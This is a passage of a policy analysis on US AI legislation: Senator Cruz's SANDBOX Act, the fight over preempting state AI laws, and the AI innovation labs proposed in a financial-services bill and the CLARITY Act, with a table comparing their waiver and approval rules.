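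At the hearing on 10 September, Cruz asked OSTP Director Michael Kratsios why the administration thought that laws such as those in California and Colorado threatened AI, and whether it supported preempting them. Erwin, in *Senator Cruz Leads on AI*, quotes Kratsios's reply that a "patchwork of state regulations is anti-innovation" and favors large companies with "armies of lawyers". Kratsios was more guarded about preemption, which he called "something to look at closely", according to Roll Call. But he added that the administration did not believe in letting the patchwork continue. Kratsios would run the sandbox, so his opinion of state laws would matter if a court considered what a waiver was meant to achieve.

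In the autumn, Republicans tried and failed to put preemption into the annual defense bill. President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December, the day after Branch testified. It directs agencies to curb state AI laws that "threaten to stymie innovation", in the words Kraus quotes. Branch had warned that a leaked draft of the order would have the Justice Department sue states. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends on lawsuits and on powers that agencies already have.

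The White House's later National Policy Framework encourages Congress to broadly preempt state AI laws, though the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that it does not bind Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. A safety group objected that the plan did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and give AI companies a duty of care.

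Branch is right that the effort to preempt state laws has been persistent and that Cruz has been central to it. It is less clear that Cruz means to use the SANDBOX Act for this. He would have little need for a separate pillar on state laws if the sandbox already dealt with them. During the budget fight, Public Citizen warned that Cruz was planning a bill to block state AI laws permanently, but the SANDBOX Act does not fit that description.

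The danger would be more serious if Congress passed the two policies together. Erwin, writing for the advocacy group Digital Liberty, welcomed the possibility of bundling all five pillars into "one big, beautiful AI package". If that package included the moratorium, a company could get a federal rule waived in a field where states could no longer enforce their own AI laws.

### One national standard or a federal minimum

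At least one supporter shares Branch's belief that the bill would affect state law. In the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, Alliance for the Future praised the bill for "creating a consistent national approach" that "helps avoid a patchwork of state laws". The bill's text supports this claim no better than it supports Branch's testimony. The bill might even make federal regulation less consistent, since two competitors could operate under different waivers. States might pass fewer laws once a federal program existed, but that is a guess.

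There is still a good case for a single national standard. A June 2025 letter from business associations, published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), counted more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in states and localities that year, though that figure exaggerates the problem because many bills never become law. The letter's better argument is that one state's rules affect residents of other states. Companies prefer to sell one product nationwide, so they may design it to satisfy the strictest state. People elsewhere then live with rules their own legislators chose not to adopt.

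Kratsios's point about lawyers is also plausible, because a large company can spread the cost of studying fifty sets of rules over more customers than a start-up can. Kraus, who is skeptical of some of Cruz's other arguments, accepts that European businesses face a similar difficulty when the European Union has no common policy and they must deal with 27 sets of rules.

Supporters disagree about how to get to a national standard. In *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), Americans for Prosperity and other groups asked Congress for a limited period of preemption while it develops a lasting framework. Erwin compares a moratorium to the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which temporarily barred certain state taxes until Congress, after several renewals, made the ban permanent. The comparison is unlikely to reassure opponents, who fear that a temporary moratorium would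 also become permanent. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objected to the ten-year moratorium because it would have blocked state action and put no national policy in its place. That objection does not apply to a national standard with real requirements.

Public Citizen wants a federal minimum that states may exceed. Its September hearing statement calls for national protections such as independent audits of high-risk AI systems and safety tests before companies release AI companions. A federal minimum would protect people in states with no AI laws and let other states respond to new harms without waiting for Congress. It would do much less for a company that wants to follow one set of rules, because the strictest state's law could still shape the product sold everywhere. Public Citizen argues that state laws have not held the industry back, citing the high valuations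 of AI companies, but this evidence is no better here than it was for federal rules.

The SANDBOX Act could also weaken a federal minimum standard. If Congress left agencies to write the detailed requirements, as it often does, companies could apply to have them waived. People in states with strong AI laws would still have some protection, but those in other states might have little beyond the right to sue.

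## The bill in the Senate Commerce Committee and similar proposals elsewhere

The SANDBOX Act has made little progress since Cruz introduced it. The Senate normally first refers a bill to the committee that handles its subject. That committee may hold a hearing, where members question witnesses, and then a markup, where they debate amendments and vote. If a majority approves the bill, the committee reports it to the full Senate, but most bills never reach that stage. If Congress does not enact the SANDBOX Act before its two-year term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse, and a member would have to introduce it again in the next Congress.

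### Fifteen months without a vote

The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on the day he introduced it. In May 2026 the Senate's record of the bill still showed only its introduction and referral. It listed no cosponsors and no related bills, where a House companion would normally appear. The bill's status was the same in June. Nothing suggests that the committee has taken it up since, so it will almost certainly lapse in January. A committee's chair largely decides which bills reach a markup, but Cruz does not appear to have explained publicly why his own has waited.

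The bill came closest to a hearing of its own on its first day, when Cruz announced it at a Commerce subcommittee hearing on the AI Action Plan, where Kratsios testified. Republicans largely supported the plan, Roll Call reported, while Democrats mostly pressed Kratsios on other matters. Gary Peters of Michigan doubted that the administration had the data standards to bring AI safely into the workplace. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, the subject of a viral deepfake earlier that year, promoted a bill to hold people and platforms responsible for deepfakes made without consent.

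Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, asked Kratsios how the administration would protect groundwater if regulators changed pollution rules under the Clean Water Act. He replied that any regulatory changes would "go through notice and comment", the process in which an agency publishes a proposal and the public responds to it. A company's waiver under Cruz's bill could skip that process.

Republican Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, also dissented, though about state laws. She said that states had played an important role because Congress had "proven incapable" of passing laws to protect creative work.

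### The AI bills that did advance

The committee has approved other AI bills in the meantime. At a single markup in 2026 it advanced three by voice vote, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*:

- The CHATBOT Act, which Cruz introduced with two Democrats and a Republican, would require parental consent before a teenager could open a chatbot account. AI companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts, and would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services.
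- The Youth AI Privacy Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey, would ban advertising to minors on chatbots and limit how long a chatbot may keep and use what a minor has told it.
- The Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act would order a study of the risk that AI toys injure children, and a joint action plan from two consumer protection agencies.

A voice vote does not record how each member voted, but it usually means that few objected. By contrast, a bill on age checks for pornography websites passed 15 to 13 on party lines at the same markup. The committee must vote on that bill again to meet the Senate's in-person attendance rules.

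All three AI bills add protections for children, and Cruz backed the most demanding of them. He evidently accepts some new AI regulation, at least to protect children. Any agency rules written to carry out the CHATBOT Act could still be waived under his SANDBOX Act.

The committee's senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, has proposed a six-point plan much closer to what Public Citizen wants. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the plan, which she released on 7 October. Under it, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would set safety standards for the most advanced AI models. Government and outside testers would examine those models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. Developers would also have to disclose risks and report safety incidents.

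The plan has no legislative text yet, and a committee aide said its penalties were still undecided. It also goes further than a Republican bill Cantwell had cosponsored earlier, which would direct the same agency to develop voluntary testing standards.

Cruz's recent comments have been about other parts of AI policy. He would like "independent judges" to have a role in AI safety, Roll Call reported, and wants a federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws". Senate Majority Leader John Thune is working on a separate AI bill without Cantwell.

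Cantwell's plan may soon matter more than Cruz's. She has chaired the committee before and could do so again under a Democratic majority. *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026) describes the Republican Senate as "outgoing". Cruz could reintroduce the SANDBOX Act in 2027, but he would probably no longer decide whether the committee voted on it.

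### A sandbox for financial firms

Six weeks before Cruz introduced his bill, members of both parties proposed a narrower sandbox for finance. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the Senate version, the *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), on 29 July 2025. French Hill, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, announced the House version (H.R. 4801) the next day. The bill was a second attempt, and FedScoop reported that its sponsors now presented it as fitting the AI Action Plan.

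Under the House Financial Services Committee's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), seven regulators, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would each run an "AI Innovation Lab". A firm they regulate could apply to test a financial product that makes "substantial use" of AI. The firm would name the regulation it wanted waived or modified and propose another way to comply. For example, a bank might offer to check an AI lending model's decisions every month instead of documenting the model in the usual way. During the test, the regulator could enforce the regulation only in the way set out in the approved alternative.

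Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee introduces new bill regulating AI in financial services* (2025), a law firm's summary, has applicants naming "regulations or statutes" to waive. The bill's text mentions only regulations at that point, so in this respect it resembles Cruz's bill. Other features differ a good deal:

| | SANDBOX Act | H.R. 4801 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Almost any business that uses AI | Firms under a federal financial regulator |
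| Who decides | The agency, then the OSTP Director on appeal | The financial regulators concerned |
| Time to decide | 90 days, plus 30 | 120 days, plus 120 |
| If the agency does not answer | The Director presumes no objection and may proceed | Automatic approval once the extension runs out |
| Length of relief | Two years, renewable up to ten | At least one year, with no stated maximum |
| Emergencies | No power to suspend a waiver | The regulator may ask a court to stop the test |
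| Company names in reports to Congress | Required | Forbidden |

The financial bill would leave the decision with expert regulators, as Nabil and other critics of Cruz's bill want. Regulators could still act against fraud and unsafe or unsound practices during a test. But the financial bill is worse than Cruz's on openness, and it would let a regulator agree to a very long test.

Public Citizen's objection to automatic approval is also stronger here than it was against the SANDBOX Act. Branch raised it in the December testimony before Hill's committee. If a bank applies on 2 January 2029, the regulator has until 2 May to decide and may extend the deadline to 30 August. If it has not decided by then, the application is approved and takes effect without any official having to act.

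The regulator would normally use its approval notice to limit the test's size or add conditions. An automatic approval would come without a notice, so presumably only the limits the bank had proposed would apply. However, the regulator would have had 240 days to act, twice as long as an agency gets under Cruz's bill.

The bill makes approval automatic only after "the expiration of the 120-day extension period" and sets no consequence for missing the first deadline without an extension. Read literally, it would let a regulator avoid automatic approval by never asking for more time. The drafters almost certainly did not intend that, and a court might read the clause more broadly.

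### The AI labs in the CLARITY Act

The proposal for the labs advanced further as part of the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, or CLARITY Act (H.R. 3633), a cryptocurrency bill of more than 600 pages. It would divide oversight of crypto markets between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The House passed the bill by 294 to 134 in July 2025, according to JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act*.

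The Senate Banking Committee's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act*, a draft that Republican senators released on 12 May 2026, does not list the labs among its sections. At the markup two days later, Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who had led the Senate version of Hill's bill, proposed adding them. The committee agreed by 15 to 9, according to Citizen Portal's *Senate Banking Committee reports Digital Asset Market Clarity Act after contentious markup* (2026), an automated summary of the meeting. Several Democratic amendments failed by 11 to 13 that day, so at least two Democrats seem to have voted for the labs.

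The committee then approved the whole bill, also by 15 to 9, in a vote the law firm Paul Hastings called bipartisan. It reported the bill to the full Senate on 1 June, according to GovInfo's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026).

On 22 July, Senate Republicans released a text merging the Banking Committee's work with an Agriculture Committee bill. The labs are in Title V, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Section-by-Section Digital Asset Market Clarity Act* (2026). Six regulators would run them. The SEC, which would have had a lab under Hill's bill, is not among them, but Title V also contains a second sandbox that the SEC and CFTC would share. Firms could use it to test innovative financial products for up to two years, with a possible extension.

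Companies could apply to the labs starting one year after the bill became law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026) says applicants would have to show that their projects promoted innovation while keeping safeguards for consumers, for financial stability and against money laundering.

Public Citizen also opposed the labs. It was one of 78 groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, Consumer Reports and the Consumer Federation of America, that signed a letter to Senate leaders on 31 July (Americans for Financial Reform, 2026). The groups accept that AI can cut costs and detect fraud, but they argue mainly that banks already use it for lending, trading and customer service under existing law, so no exemption is necessary. They warn of discrimination in lending, abusive debt collection and accounts frozen by faulty fraud detection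 systems. According to JURIST, supporters respond that a sandbox gives businesses room to develop new technology while regulators assess the risks.

The existing use of AI in banking is a good argument against a sandbox, and a better one than the high valuations that Public Citizen cited in 2025. It shows that the rules do not keep AI out of banking, though a particular rule might still block a particular product.

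Other parts of the letter overstate the problem. The groups call the entry threshold "woefully low". The official summary partly supports this, since a project that poses no systemic risk need only serve the public interest, improve efficiency or increase competitiveness. But Davis Wright Tremaine describes a stricter test that includes consumer protection. The groups also warn that people harmed by AI would have "little to no path for redress", but the July text preserves existing private rights to sue over fraud, deceptive practices and similar misconduct, as well as the power of federal and state authorities to act against it.

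In its own letter on 5 August, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) called the Title V sandbox "essentially another try" at preempting state AI laws, but it did not cite a clause that would do this. The official summary does not mention state law when describing the labs. The CLARITY Act does expressly preempt some state law, but only on securities and the regulation of crypto businesses. As with Branch's testimony on the SANDBOX Act, the claim is stronger than the evidence supports.

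The federation may also have confused the two sandboxes. It objects that firms would qualify as small businesses and then have a reason to stay small. That objection seems to apply to the SEC and CFTC program rather than the labs, which would be open to regulated firms in general, including large banks.

The full Senate never voted separately on the labs. On 15 September a motion to take up the CLARITY Act failed 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) attributed the defeat to entrenched Democratic opposition. Opponents thought the bill's crypto rules were too lenient. In July, Davis Wright Tremaine had expected another dispute, over limits on officials' own crypto ventures, to be among the biggest obstacles. The vote is therefore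 weak evidence of what senators think about AI sandboxes.

The CLARITY Act was still pending in the autumn, but it faces the same January deadline as Cruz's bill. In a report that Bulusu summarizes, two crypto firms call passage before then possible but unlikely. One industry executive expects the bill to stay stalled until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026). If it lapses, so do the labs, Hill's bill and its Senate version. The labs may have the better chance of returning, because they have already had Democratic sponsors.
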